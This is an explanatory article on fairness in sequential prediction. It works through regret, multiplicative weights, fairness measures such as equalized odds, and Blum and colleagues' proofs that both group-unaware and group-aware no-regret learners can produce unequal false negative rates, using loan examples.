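# Using group membership to correct discrimination in sequential prediction, and when it fails

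## What are group-aware and group-unaware learners, and how is their fairness measured?

In sequential prediction, also called online learning, a machine learning algorithm (the learner) makes a prediction about one case, receives the outcome, and adjusts before the next case. The learner usually works from a set of fixed rules, called predictors or experts. In each round it chooses which predictor to follow, and over time it chooses those with the best record more often. When the cases are people, the learner may make more mistakes about one group, such as a race or a sex, than about another. A group-unaware learner chooses a predictor without using the group membership of the current person or of earlier ones. A group-aware learner is given the person's group before predicting and may use it.

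### One loan at a time

Take a lender that decides on loan applications one by one. A positive outcome means that the applicant repays, and a positive prediction means that the lender approves the loan. The lender has two predictors, one that looks at income and one that looks at credit history. Blum, Gunasekar and colleagues (2018), in *On preserving non-discrimination when combining expert advice*, describe a round of this process in four steps:

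1. An applicant arrives, who belongs to some group.
2. The learner commits to a probability for each predictor, for example 70% for the income rule and 30% for the history rule.
3. Each predictor makes its prediction, and the true outcome appears.
4. The learner observes the loss of every predictor (0 for a correct prediction, 1 for a wrong one, something in between for a prediction in the form of a probability). Its own expected loss is the average of these, weighted by the probabilities from step 2.

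In step 4, the basic theory assumes that the learner sees every outcome, but a lender does not. A refused applicant has no loan to repay, so nobody finds out whether the refusal was a mistake. The Philadelphia Fed's *Advancing Fairness in Lending Through Machine Learning*, which uses real credit records, has to estimate those missing outcomes.

The theory also requires no assumption about how outcomes are generated. They may be chosen by an adversary who knows the learner's algorithm and works against it. An oblivious adversary fixes its choices in advance, while an adaptive one reacts to what has happened so far. In lending, repayment shifts with the economy, and as Blum and colleagues point out, a loan granted today can affect whether the borrower, or people around the borrower, can repay later ones. A guarantee against an adversary covers all such cases.

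### Multiplicative weights and regret

The standard way to choose among predictors is the multiplicative weights method. *The Multiplicative Weights Update Method* (Arora, Hazan and Kale, 2012) traces it through game theory, optimization and machine learning, where researchers discovered it several times. Every predictor starts with weight 1. In each round, the learner follows one predictor, chosen with probability proportional to its weight. After each round, the learner multiplies each weight by $(1-\eta)^{\text{loss}}$, where $\eta$ is a learning rate of at most 1/2, so a predictor's weight shrinks only when it is wrong.

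With $\eta = 1/2$ (much too jumpy for real use, but easy to follow), three rounds might go like this:

| Round | Income rule | History rule | Probability of following income / history | Learner's expected loss | Weights afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | wrong | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 / 0.5 |
| 2 | right | wrong | 0.67 / 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 / 0.25 |
| 3 | wrong | right | 0.80 / 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.5 / 0.25 |

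The learner's total expected loss is 1.63. The best single predictor in hindsight is the income rule, with one error. The difference, 0.63, is the learner's regret. In general, if $L$ is the learner's total expected loss over $T$ rounds and $L_f$ is the total loss of predictor $f$,

$$\text{regret} = L - \min_f L_f .$$

A learner has "no regret" if its regret grows more slowly than $T$, so that the average regret per round vanishes.

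Multiplicative weights has this property, and the reason is short. The total weight in the example falls from 2 to 1.5, then to 1.25, then to 0.75. In every round it shrinks by a factor of at most $1 - \eta \times$ (the learner's expected loss), so a learner that keeps losing drives the total down fast. But the total can never fall below the weight of the best predictor, which has shrunk only as often as that predictor erred. Putting the two facts together gives, for $d$ predictors and every predictor $f$,

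$$L \le (1+\eta)\,L_f + \frac{\ln d}{\eta}.$$

Arora and colleagues stress that the argument needs no assumptions about the sequence of events, which may even depend on the learner's current weights. With a good choice of $\eta$, the regret grows like the square root of $T$. *Tight Lower Bounds for Multiplicative Weights Algorithmic Families* (2016) gives the regret as $\sqrt{T \ln d / 2}$. With two predictors, that is about 59 extra errors for 10,000 applicants (0.6% of decisions) and about 589 for a million (0.06%).

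Much of the fairness theory uses a looser standard called approximate regret, $L - (1+\varepsilon)L_f$ for some small $\varepsilon$, which lets the learner do slightly worse than the predictor, in proportion to the predictor's loss. In the example, approximate regret is 0.53 when $\varepsilon = 0.1$. Every no-regret learner also has vanishing approximate regret, so an impossibility proof for all learners that meet the looser standard also rules out no-regret learners. Groupwise regret is measured separately on each group's members, against the best predictor for that group.

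### The fairness measures on one table

Suppose the lender has now dealt with 160 applicants, 100 from group A and 60 from group B, and that the outcomes of refused applicants are somehow known. Group B is the minority, and its share of arrivals is $b = 0.375$.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, repays | 40 | 16 |
| Refused, would have repaid | 10 | 8 |
| Approved, defaults | 10 | 4 |
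| Refused, would have defaulted | 40 | 32 |
| False negative rate | 10/50 = 20% | 8/24 = 33% |
| False positive rate | 10/50 = 20% | 4/36 = 11% |
| Error rate | 20/100 = 20% | 12/60 = 20% |
| Approval rate | 50/100 = 50% | 20/60 = 33% |
| Repayment among the approved | 40/50 = 80% | 16/20 = 80% |
| Repayment among the refused | 10/50 = 20% | 8/40 = 20% |

The false negative rate is the share refused among applicants who would have repaid. The false positive rate is the share approved among applicants who would have defaulted. (Some work on credit calls default the "positive" outcome, which swaps the two.) Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed equalized odds, which requires both rates to be equal across groups. Their weaker version, equal opportunity, requires only equal false negative rates. This lender fails both requirements because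 a creditworthy applicant has a one in three chance of refusal in group B and a one in five chance in group A.

Yet the lender satisfies equalized error rates, which requires the average loss to be the same in each group, regardless of the type of error. Yang, Huang and Chang (2025) call this accuracy parity in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features*. It suits cases where all mistakes are about equally harmful, such as wrong treatments in medicine. Blum and colleagues, who suggested it for sequential prediction, also give an example of blatant discrimination that satisfies it. Suppose two ethnic groups are the same size, and each has as many qualified as unqualified college applicants. A racist admissions officer who admits everyone from one group and nobody from the other has a 50% error rate in both.

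Demographic parity compares approval rates and ignores outcomes. The lender fails it because its approval rates for the two groups are 50% and 33%. A lender with perfect foresight would also fail it, because it would approve the 50% of group A and the 40% of group B who repay. Hardt and colleagues count this against demographic parity, since it is hard to call a perfect prediction discriminatory.

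Calibration requires scores to match outcome rates within each group, so 80% of the people in a group who receive a score of 80% should turn out positive. If an approval counts as a score of 80% and a refusal as a score of 20%, this lender is perfectly calibrated but still fails equalized odds. Hardt and colleagues cite a result by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan that the two criteria are generally incompatible, because calibration pushes error rates apart when groups repay at different rates. Calibration can also be lost when scores are turned into yes-or-no decisions. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) found that, among applicants approved by the most accurate group-aware classifier on FICO credit scores, 91% of white applicants and 79% of black applicants did not default, although the underlying scores were calibrated.

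So the choice of measure decides whether this lender counts as fair, before any question of learning comes up.

### Fair in isolation, fair in composition

A sequential learner divides probability among predictors, so Blum and colleagues count its errors in fractions. If it gives probability 0.8 to a predictor that would refuse a creditworthy applicant and 0.2 to one that would approve, the applicant adds 0.8 to the false negatives. The learner's false negative rate for a group is the average of these fractions over all the group's creditworthy applicants in the whole run. Over a long run, a few bad decisions have little effect on this rate, and the learner has some room to make up later for early errors.

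A predictor is fair in isolation for a given error rate if that rate is the same in every group on every sequence. This is a strict requirement, and the predictors that meet it in the proofs are very simple. One approves everybody, so its false negative rate is 0% in every group. Another refuses everybody, so its rate is 100%. A third errs with the same fixed probability whoever applies. A predictor can be fair in isolation for one error rate but not for another. On the 160 applicants above, the rule that approves everybody has equal false negative rates, but its overall error rate is 50% in group A and 60% in group B.

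A learner is $\alpha$-fair in composition if, whenever it combines predictors that are fair in isolation, its expected error rates in any two groups differ by at most $\alpha$. The definition applies only where the expected number of relevant cases in each group grows in proportion to $T$, so a learner is not judged unfair on the basis of a few cases. The assumption that every predictor is already fair is very favourable to the learner, and it means that any unfairness must come from how the learner combines them.

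### Three levels of information

The group-unaware learner keeps a single list of weights for all applicants and updates it the same way whoever applies. It never uses group membership, even in its records of past rounds. This restriction applies to how the learner chooses a predictor, and others may still be able to infer an applicant's group. When the learner also receives personal details, these often reveal the group, a problem that Hardt and colleagues discuss as "redundant encodings".

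In an intermediate case, the learner predicts without the group and finds out afterwards. Chzhen, Giraud and Stoltz (2021), in *A Unified Approach to Fair Online Learning via Blackwell Approachability*, study this protocol. Nature draws each person's group and other features from a fixed distribution, the learner sees only the other features, and the group comes out at the end of the round along with the payoff. A lender in this position can notice that it has been refusing too many creditworthy people from group B. It can respond by changing its policy for everyone, or for applicants whose other features suggest group B, but it cannot look up the next applicant's group. (Chzhen and colleagues call this learner "unaware". In the stricter sense of Blum and colleagues it is not, because it uses past groups.)

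The group-aware learner receives the group label before making each prediction. It can keep separate weights for groups A and B, or follow the income rule for one group and the history rule for the other. Chzhen and colleagues cover this case in the same framework by adding the group to the learner's features. Their fairness constraints include a cap on the gap between the groups' average payoffs. This constraint corresponds to equalized error rates when the payoff is the negative of the loss, and to demographic parity when the payoff is the forecast itself.

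### Why the problem is easy when people arrive at random

If applicants come independently from one fixed distribution and every predictor is fair in isolation, the learner doesn't need to know the group. Say the income rule errs on 20% of applicants and the history rule on 30%. After 500 applicants, the history rule has made about 50 more errors. With $\eta = 0.1$, its weight is then $0.9^{50}$, or about half a percent, of the income rule's. From then on the learner almost always follows the income rule, which treats the groups equally, so the learner does too. The first few hundred decisions matter less to the average as more applicants arrive. Blum and colleagues call this case trivial because, with $d$ predictors, the learner needs only on the order of $\log d$ rounds to find the best one.

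The argument holds only if the same predictor stays best throughout. If a different predictor becomes best halfway through, and one group's creditworthy applicants mostly come before the change while the other's mostly come after, the learner in effect judges the two groups by different predictors. Blum and colleagues proved that a no-regret, group-unaware learner can then be unfair even though every predictor is fair.

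### Group-specific thresholds on a fixed dataset

Knowing the group fixes a similar problem on fixed data, which is a good reason to expect it to fix this one. Lenders commonly approve everyone whose credit score is above a threshold. *Attacking discrimination with smarter machine learning*, by Wattenberg, Viégas and Hardt, simulates a bank that earns 300 dollars on each repaid loan and loses 700 on each default, so a loan is worth making when the chance of repayment exceeds 70%. The simulation's blue and orange groups are equally likely to repay, but their scores are distributed differently. Under the most profitable shared threshold, the orange group gets fewer loans, and its creditworthy members do worse than the blue group's.

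Hardt and colleagues correct such a score without retraining anything. For equal opportunity, they pick a target false negative rate, find the threshold that produces it in each group, and search for the target that costs the lender least. Equalized odds is harder because one threshold per group has to match two rates. Usually no pair of thresholds does, so they randomize.

The same method can be applied to the 160 applicants, where the only "score" is the original yes or no. Suppose the lender randomly cancels about 14% of its group A approvals and randomly approves about 7% of the group B applicants it had refused. Both groups then have a false negative rate of 31% and a false positive rate of 17%. Apart from rounding, this is the most accurate way to equalize both rates using only the original decisions and the group. However, the expected number of errors rises from 32 to about 38, and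 creditworthy applicants in group A do quite a lot worse while those in group B gain only slightly. The groups' overall error rates, which were equal before, now differ slightly (24% and 23%).

On real scores the price can be large. Hardt and colleagues took 301,536 credit scores from 2003 and a lender that breaks even when 82% of borrowers do not default, and compared its profit under several rules with the maximum possible:

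| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| One threshold for all races | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

Equalized odds costs so much because the lender has to classify everyone as poorly as it classifies the group that is hardest to classify. Randomizing also produces some strange results for individuals. In a similar credit dataset, *Equalised Odds is not Equal Individual Odds* (2023) found that some white applicants got a 50% chance of a loan and some black applicants got a 97.2% chance. Neither probability was available to applicants in the other group.

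Setting thresholds to equalise only false negative rates avoids the coin-flipping. Meursault, Moulton and colleagues (2022), in *One Threshold Doesn't Fit All*, tested such thresholds on US credit records from 2000 to 2021, grouping people by neighbourhood income. Under a single threshold, creditworthy people in lower-income areas were about 6 percentage points less likely than those elsewhere to be classified as creditworthy. A lower threshold for those areas greatly reduced the gap, but it also meant approving more people who went on to default.

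All these repairs start from a known relation between score, group and outcome. Hardt and colleagues assume that the lender has at least an estimate of it from past data before setting any threshold. A sequential learner has to decide while that relation is still unfolding, and possibly changing. It cannot reverse past refusals and can only compensate by treating later applicants differently. Its predictors are already fair, unlike Hardt and colleagues' scores, but Blum and colleagues proved that even a group-aware learner can fail to achieve equalized odds when the groups are sufficiently unequal in size.

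## How can a learner that ignores groups make fair predictors unfair?

The unfairness of a group-unaware learner can be large even when it chooses between only two predictors and both are fair. Blum and colleagues prove this in their Theorem 1. In slightly simplified form:

> For every gap $\alpha < 3/8$, there is an $\varepsilon > 0$ such that every group-unaware learner with vanishing $\varepsilon$-approximate regret has, on some sequence of people, expected false negative rates that differ by at least $\alpha$ between two groups.

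The groups in this sequence are equal in size, and in expectation half of each group is positive. Only the order of the outcomes is unbalanced, and the adversary is oblivious.

### Two predictors and two phases

Each person belongs to group A or group B with equal probability. The learner has two predictors, both fair in isolation for false negatives and for false positives:

- The negative predictor refuses everyone.
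- The unbiased predictor errs with probability $\beta = 1/4 + \sqrt{\varepsilon}$ on every person, whatever their group or outcome.

Members of group A are positive half the time in both phases. Members of group B are always negative in Phase I, the first half of the run, and always positive in Phase II.

A quarter of the people in Phase I are positive, so the negative predictor errs on 25% of them, slightly less than the unbiased predictor does. In Phase II three quarters are positive, so the negative predictor errs on 75%, while the unbiased predictor still errs on just over 25%. A learner with low regret follows the negative predictor first and then switches to the unbiased one.

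The table shows the idealized result for 8,000 people, in which every group and outcome appears in exactly its expected number, the unbiased predictor errs exactly 25% of the time, and the learner follows only the negative predictor in Phase I and only the unbiased predictor in Phase II.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Phase I: refused, would have repaid | 1,000 of 1,000 | none to refuse |
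| Phase I: approved, defaults | 0 of 1,000 | 0 of 2,000 |
| Phase II: refused, would have repaid | 250 of 1,000 | 500 of 2,000 |
| Phase II: approved, defaults | 250 of 1,000 | none to approve |
| False negative rate | 1,250/2,000 = 62.5% | 500/2,000 = 25% |
| False positive rate | 250/2,000 = 12.5% | 0/2,000 = 0% |
| Error rate | 1,500/4,000 = 37.5% | 500/4,000 = 12.5% |

The false negative rates differ by 37.5 percentage points, or 3/8. The false positive rates and the overall error rates also differ, and group A has the higher rate each time.

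A real learner needs time to identify the better predictor. Suppose the unbiased predictor errs on 30% of people, the learner uses multiplicative weights with $\eta = 0.05$, and people arrive evenly mixed within each phase. The learner then gives the unbiased predictor about 7% of the probability in Phase I and takes about 440 rounds of Phase II to switch. The false negative rates are about 67% for group A and 38% for group B. The gap is smaller than in the idealized case, but it is still 29 points.

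### Where the gap comes from

In the idealized stream, the learner refuses every creditworthy person in Phase I and a quarter of them in Phase II, and this is true of both groups. But half of group A's creditworthy people arrive in Phase I, and none of group B's do. In general, for a learner that follows one policy in each phase,

$$\text{gap} = (s_A - s_B)\,(r_1 - r_2),$$

where $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the shares of each group's positives that arrive in Phase I, and $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the learner's false negative rates in the two phases. Here this is $(50\% - 0\%) \times (100\% - 25\%) = 37.5\%$. The gap disappears if the positives of both groups are spread over time in the same way, or if the learner never changes its policy.

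The learner is right to follow the negative predictor in Phase I, since that predictor is more accurate at that point, but it is more accurate only because everyone in group B defaults. It errs half the time on group A, so a separate learner for group A would favor the unbiased predictor from the start. Group B's defaults lead the shared learner to follow the negative predictor, and the only creditworthy people this harms in Phase I are in group A.

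If the same 8,000 people arrived in random order, the negative predictor would be wrong about 50% of the time throughout, and the learner would soon settle on the unbiased predictor, with a false negative rate of about 25% in both groups.

### Why the learner can't just stay with the unbiased predictor

In the idealized stream, a learner that followed the unbiased predictor throughout would make 2,000 errors. The learner that switches also makes 2,000 (1,500 in group A and 500 in group B), so its unfairness doesn't improve overall accuracy in this run.

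In Phase I, the learner doesn't know what Phase II will look like. If the learner follows the unbiased predictor too much in Phase I, the adversary uses an alternative Phase II in which everyone in both groups is negative. The adversary knows the learner's algorithm, so it can work out in advance whether the learner will do this.

Let $N$ be the expected number of Phase I rounds in which the learner follows the unbiased predictor, counting probabilities as fractions of a round. The negative predictor has an expected loss of 1/4 per round, or $T/8$ over the $T/2$ rounds of Phase I. Each round with the unbiased predictor costs $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ more, so the learner's loss in Phase I is

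$$\frac{T}{8} + \sqrt{\varepsilon}\,N .$$

Suppose $N$ is greater than $\sqrt{\varepsilon}\,T$. The adversary then makes everyone negative in Phase II, and the negative predictor finishes with a total loss of only $T/8$. The learner can't win back what it lost in Phase I, because no loss is below zero. Its approximate regret against the negative predictor is therefore more than

$$\frac{T}{8} + \varepsilon T - (1+\varepsilon)\frac{T}{8} = \frac{7}{8}\,\varepsilon T .$$

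This grows in proportion to $T$, so the learner doesn't have vanishing approximate regret. Every learner with vanishing approximate regret must keep $N$ at or below $\sqrt{\varepsilon}\,T$. The adversary never uses the all-negative Phase II against such a learner, but the possibility of it is enough to keep the learner using the negative predictor.

Once Phase II begins with group B all positive, the learner has to switch away from the negative predictor quickly. Its loss by then is at best $T/8$, almost the same as the unbiased predictor's, so it has little room for extra loss. Each further round with the negative predictor adds 3/4 to its loss on average, instead of roughly 1/4. Blum and colleagues calculate that if the learner uses the negative predictor for more than $16\sqrt{\varepsilon}\,T$ rounds of Phase II, its approximate regret against the unbiased predictor exceeds $\sqrt{\varepsilon}\,T$,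 which again grows in proportion to $T$.

These two limits concern the learner's behaviour in total. To get from there to the separate groups, the proof uses the fact that the learner is group-unaware. Because it can't save the negative predictor for group A, half of the remaining Phase II rounds with that predictor, at most $8\sqrt{\varepsilon}\,T$, fall on group B, which has about $T/4$ positives. For large $T$ the actual numbers of positives stay close to their expected values, and the false negative rates satisfy

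$$\text{FNR}(A) \ge \frac{5}{8} - \sqrt{\varepsilon}, \qquad \text{FNR}(B) \le \frac{1}{4} + 33\sqrt{\varepsilon}.$$

The gap is at least $3/8 - 34\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. (The paper mistakenly prints a plus sign before the last term.) The constants are loose, and the bound is positive only when $\varepsilon$ is less than about 0.00012. But a no-regret learner has vanishing approximate regret for every $\varepsilon$, however small, so it can't avoid a gap arbitrarily close to 3/8.

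The theorem depends on the no-regret standard, which rules out any fixed percentage of extra errors. If the unbiased predictor errs on 26% of people, following it throughout Phase I adds about 40 errors in a run of 8,000, or 0.5% of decisions. If it errs on 30%, following it adds 200 errors, or 2.5%. A lender could decide to accept a fixed percentage and would then avoid this particular gap, but a group-unaware learner keeps no records that would show when this is worthwhile.

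### Other ways in which order matters

Fair parts can make an unfair whole outside learning too. Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, give the example of a company that interviews candidates one by one and stops when it hires someone. It may judge every candidate fairly, but people with friends at the company hear about the job first and get the early interviews. The order matters here because hiring one person fills the job. Theorem 1 involves no shortage of loans; earlier outcomes instead change how the learner treats later people.

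The order of training data also affects neural networks, which usually go through the data many times, shuffled. Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, trained networks to predict from US census data whether a person has a high income, and measured the gap in error rates between men and women during training. Across 50 runs with the same data order but different starting weights, the gaps rose and fell almost together (average correlation 0.94). With the same starting weights and different orders, the correlation was 0.04. They could also shift accuracy from one group to the other in a single pass through the data by choosing which examples came last, with a fairly small effect on overall accuracy.

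In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) found something similar in speech recognition. They trained the same system six times on 460 hours of speech, changing only the random seed, which sets the data order among other things. The error rate for Black speakers varied by 4.68 percentage points between runs. Data order is probably the main cause, because most of the variation in the fairness gap remained when they switched off dropout, another source of randomness. The seed had a weaker effect when they trained on 960 hours of more varied speech.

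Both experiments make it plausible that order alone can decide which group does worse, but the mechanism differs from the one in Theorem 1. These networks finish training before anyone relies on them, and the most recent examples influence the finished network most. In Theorem 1, the harm falls on people who arrive while the learner is still learning, and the final policy is perfectly fair.

### Are the assumptions reasonable?

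The reviewers of Blum and colleagues' paper for NIPS 2018, a machine learning conference, had doubts about the set-up. One found it a strong assumption that every predictor is perfectly fair. The reviewer accepted the assumption for the impossibility results, but didn't find the paper's positive results practically useful.

Assuming that the predictors are exactly fair makes the impossibility result stronger. A method that guaranteed fairness with predictors that need not be exactly fair would also have to work in the special case where they are, and Theorem 1 shows that no group-unaware, no-regret learner can do that. The gap also doesn't depend on exact fairness. If the unbiased predictor's error rate were 24% for group A and 26% for group B, the idealized gap would be 36 points instead of 37.5.

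Asiaee and Aryan (2026) prove in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* that, under one condition, a real predictor can stay fair while the groups' outcomes change as much as they do here. Suppose that repayment becomes more common in one group, but that within each group, people who repay look the same to the predictor as before, and so do people who default. A fixed predictor then keeps the same false negative and false positive rates in each group, because each rate is calculated only among people with the same outcome. If it satisfied equalized odds before the change, it still does afterwards. The unfairness therefore comes from the learner's response to the change in group B's outcomes, not from the change itself.

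The evidence on whether the condition holds is mixed. *Retiring Adult* (2021) followed income predictors trained on US census data from 2014, and found that their violations of equal opportunity stayed almost constant in later years, even as their accuracy fell. By contrast, *Emerging algorithmic bias* (Davis, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) studied 1.7 million operations on US veterans, using models trained on data from 2013 to predict death, readmission and pneumonia after surgery. Over ten years without updates to the models, the difference between men and women in specificity (the share of true negatives predicted negative) widened for all three outcomes.

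The same NIPS reviewer questioned the use of an adversary and suggested drawing outcomes from a distribution instead. Theorem 1 comes close to this, because the groups arrive at random and the outcomes follow one fixed distribution in the first half and another in the second. The adversary does little more than change the distribution once, and a lender can face such a change without an adversary. *FEAMOE* (2022), which tested models on US mortgage records from 2007 to 2017, found that both accuracy and fairness drifted over the years.

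The size of the change is harder to defend, because no real group goes from never repaying to always repaying. The gap shrinks when the change is milder. Suppose 20% of group B are positive in Phase I and 80% in Phase II, and the unbiased predictor errs on 36% of people. The negative predictor still errs slightly less than the unbiased one in Phase I (35%) and much more in Phase II (65%). By the formula above, the gap is $(50\% - 20\%) \times (100\% - 36\%)$, or about 19 points. If group B goes only from 40% to 60%, and the unbiased predictor errs on 46%, the gap is about 5 points.

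The other two reviewers complained that the paper had no real-world example or experiments. The study by Davis and colleagues is probably the closest to a real-world example, although they recalibrated a single model instead of switching between fair ones, and their main results concern accuracy, specificity and calibration, not false negative rates. They kept one version of each model unchanged and corrected a second version whenever its predictions became unreliable for patients as a whole. For readmission, these updates brought the accuracy gap between men and women back to about its original size. For pneumonia, the updates improved calibration more for men than for women, and in later years left a larger calibration gap than there was without them. The researchers think this is probably because men had about ten times as many of the operations.

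## Can a learner that knows the group equalize false negative rates?

Knowing each applicant's group helps with the stream behind Theorem 1. A learner that keeps separate weights for the two groups soon settles on the unbiased predictor for group A, and group A's false negative rate drops from 62.5% to about 25%. But group B does worse than before, with a false negative rate of 50%. Everyone in group B defaults in Phase I, so its weights come to favor refusal so strongly that the learner needs a third of Phase II to switch. A learner that discounted old evidence would switch sooner and could bring both groups close to 25%.

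So perhaps some cleverer use of the group would always work. Blum and colleagues prove in their Theorem 2 that it doesn't, at least when the groups differ in size. In slightly simplified form:

> For every minority share $b < 0.49$, every gap $\alpha < \frac{0.49 - 0.99b}{1-b}$, and every small enough $\varepsilon$, any learner with vanishing $\varepsilon$-approximate regret has expected false negative rates that differ by at least $\alpha$ between the two groups on some sequence of people. This is true even if the learner sees each person's group before predicting.

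Equal false negative rates are easy to achieve on their own, by approving everybody. The difficulty is to combine them with low regret.

### Creditworthy only when refused

Each arriving applicant belongs to the minority with probability $b$ and to the majority otherwise. The learner has two predictors, each fair in isolation: the negative predictor from Theorem 1 and a positive predictor, which approves everyone.

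The adversary is adaptive. Before it fixes an outcome, it knows the probability that the learner has just given to each predictor. It has no say in who arrives, although *Towards Reducing Biases in Combining Multiple Experts Online* (2019) describes it that way. It sets the outcomes as follows:

1. Phase I lasts for $T/101$ rounds, about 1% of the run. Every majority applicant defaults. A minority applicant repays if the learner gives the negative predictor a probability of at least $(99-2\varepsilon)/100$, which is just under 99%, and defaults otherwise.
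2. In Phase II, every majority applicant repays and every minority applicant defaults.
3. There is also an alternative Phase II, in which everyone defaults. The adversary uses it against a learner that reaches the 99% threshold for too few minority applicants in Phase I. "Too few" means fewer than $cbT$ in expectation, where $c = 1/101^2$, or about 1 in 10,000.

In Phase I, a minority applicant is creditworthy only when the learner is almost certain to refuse. The learner could defeat this plan by always giving the positive predictor slightly more than 1% probability for minority applicants. They would then all default, so there would be no creditworthy ones for the learner to refuse.

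The no-regret requirement forbids this. Suppose the learner reaches the threshold for fewer than $cbT$ minority applicants. Phase I contains $bT/101 = 101\,cbT$ of them, so more than $100\,cbT$ default while the learner gives the positive predictor a probability of more than $(1+2\varepsilon)/100$. The learner's expected loss is therefore more than

$$100\,cbT \times \frac{1+2\varepsilon}{100} = (1+2\varepsilon)\,cbT .$$

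The adversary now uses the alternative Phase II, so the negative predictor errs only on the minority applicants who repaid in Phase I, and there are fewer than $cbT$ of those. The learner's approximate regret against it is more than

$$(1+2\varepsilon)\,cbT - (1+\varepsilon)\,cbT = \varepsilon\,cbT,$$

which grows in proportion to $T$. This proves the first of the theorem's three claims: a learner with vanishing approximate regret must reach the threshold for at least $cbT$ minority applicants, so it always faces the regular Phase II.

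The second claim follows because the only minority applicants who repay are those for whom the learner was at or above the threshold. The minority's false negative rate is therefore at least about 99%.

This argument depends on a small number of errors. In a run of 1,020,100 applicants (chosen to give round numbers in both phases) with a minority share of 20%, a learner that stayed just below the threshold for all 2,020 minority applicants in Phase I would make about 20 extra errors. The no-regret standard still rules this out, because 20 errors per million applicants is a fixed proportion.

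### What it would cost to make amends

Suppose in this run the learner uses multiplicative weights with $\eta = 0.1$ and keeps separate weights for the two groups, and the adversary's threshold is exactly 99%. After 44 minority applicants have defaulted, the probability on the negative predictor passes 99%. The next minority applicant repays, which lowers the probability to just below the threshold, so the one after that defaults. Repayments and defaults keep alternating in this way until Phase I ends.

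| | Minority | Majority |
|---|---|---|
| Phase I: applicants who repay | 988 of 2,020 | 0 of 8,080 |
| Phase II: applicants who repay | 0 of 202,000 | 808,000 of 808,000 |
| Creditworthy applicants refused | about 979 of 988 | about 8,080 of 808,000 |
| False negative rate | 99% | 1% |

The learner sees every outcome, so it can tell at the end of Phase I that it has refused nearly all the creditworthy minority applicants. On a fixed dataset, a lender would correct this by lowering the minority's threshold, as Hardt and colleagues do. In Phase II, a lower threshold only adds bad loans, because no minority applicant in that phase is creditworthy. The minority's false negative rate therefore stays at 99% whatever the learner does, and the learner can narrow the gap only by refusing majority applicants who would repay.

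The learner can close part of the gap without incurring regret. It makes about 9,100 errors in the whole run, while the best single predictor, the positive one, makes about 211,000, mostly on minority applicants in Phase II. The learner makes far fewer because it can refuse one group while approving the other, which neither predictor can do. It could therefore refuse about 202,000 more creditworthy majority applicants without making more errors than the positive predictor. That would raise the majority's false negative rate from 1% to 26% and reduce the gap from 98 percentage points to 73. Closing the gap entirely would require refusing about 590,000 more. The learner would then have refused about 800,000 creditworthy majority applicants to match a false negative rate that came from refusing fewer than 1,000 creditworthy minority applicants earlier in the run.

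The third claim puts a general limit on this remedy. The positive predictor errs at most on everyone in Phase I and on the minority in Phase II, which makes $T/101 + b \times 100T/101$ errors. Each creditworthy majority applicant whom the learner refuses is an error too, so a no-regret learner can't refuse more of them than that, apart from a vanishing fraction of $T$. There are $(1-b) \times 100T/101$ such applicants. Dividing the one by the other gives, for small $\varepsilon$ and large $T$,

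$$\text{FNR(majority)} \le \frac{b+0.01}{1-b}.$$

Blum and colleagues simplify by putting 0.49 in place of $b$ in the numerator. The limit is then $0.5/(1-b)$, and subtracting it from 0.99 gives the gap in the theorem. This is a large concession when the minority is small, as the last column shows:

| Minority share $b$ | Gap guaranteed by Theorem 2 | Highest majority rate that regret allows, keeping $b$ | Gap, keeping $b$ |
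|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.12 | 0.87 |
| 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.68 | 0.31 |
| 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 |

The group sizes matter because regret counts errors on everybody. Relative to the positive predictor, the learner makes one fewer error on each minority applicant in Phase II and one more on each majority applicant it refuses for the sake of equality. With a minority of 10%, it avoids one error for every nine majority applicants. With groups of nearly equal size, it avoids almost one for each, and could refuse almost the entire majority. The limit of 0.49 comes from the round numbers in the proof. With a shorter Phase I and a higher threshold, the same argument works for every $b$ below 1/2, and the gap can come arbitrarily close to $(1-2b)/(1-b)$.

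Equalized odds requires equal false negative rates, so Theorem 2 rules it out too. Swapping the two outcomes and the two predictors gives the same result for false positive rates.

### Levelling down

Philosophers call making one group worse off without making the other better off "levelling down". Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that it is common in fair machine learning and that people who build such systems can rarely justify it. Their main example is an imaginary system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. Its developers can relabel some Black patients whose risk is uncertain from low risk to high risk, which catches more cancers but leads to some unnecessary scans. At some point, further relabelling reduces accuracy too much. If a gap remains, they can close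 it by relabelling white patients from high risk to low risk. More white patients then go without follow-up care, and no Black patient benefits.

Standard methods for enforcing equality usually both raise performance for the disadvantaged group and lower it for the advantaged one. Mittelstadt and colleagues found this when they ran example code for two widely used toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. It happens because these methods search for the most accurate way to reach equality. Changing predictions the classifier is unsure about reduces accuracy only slightly, and both groups contain such cases.

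In Theorem 2 the helpful half of this procedure has no effect, because no creditworthy minority applicants remain in Phase II. The harmful half also causes unusually many errors, because all majority applicants repay and every refusal is therefore a mistake. A report that gave only the difference between the groups would still show an improvement from 98 points to 73. Mittelstadt and colleagues criticize such reports because a single number for the gap doesn't show whether anybody gained.

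Blum and Lykouris, two of the researchers behind Theorem 2, later came to doubt the goal of equalizing error rates. In *Advancing subgroup fairness via sleeping experts* (2019), they consider a health system that makes errors on a minority because it has too little data about them, and deliberately treats the majority worse "to make amends". They call this clearly inappropriate. Where people want an accurate prediction, as patients do, they would ask the learner to predict well for each group, compared with the best predictor for that group, rather than equally well for all groups. They still see a use for equal error rates in settings such as criminal justice, where a defendant's interests can conflict with accurate prediction, and where a gap can reveal an inequity that needs a remedy outside the algorithm.

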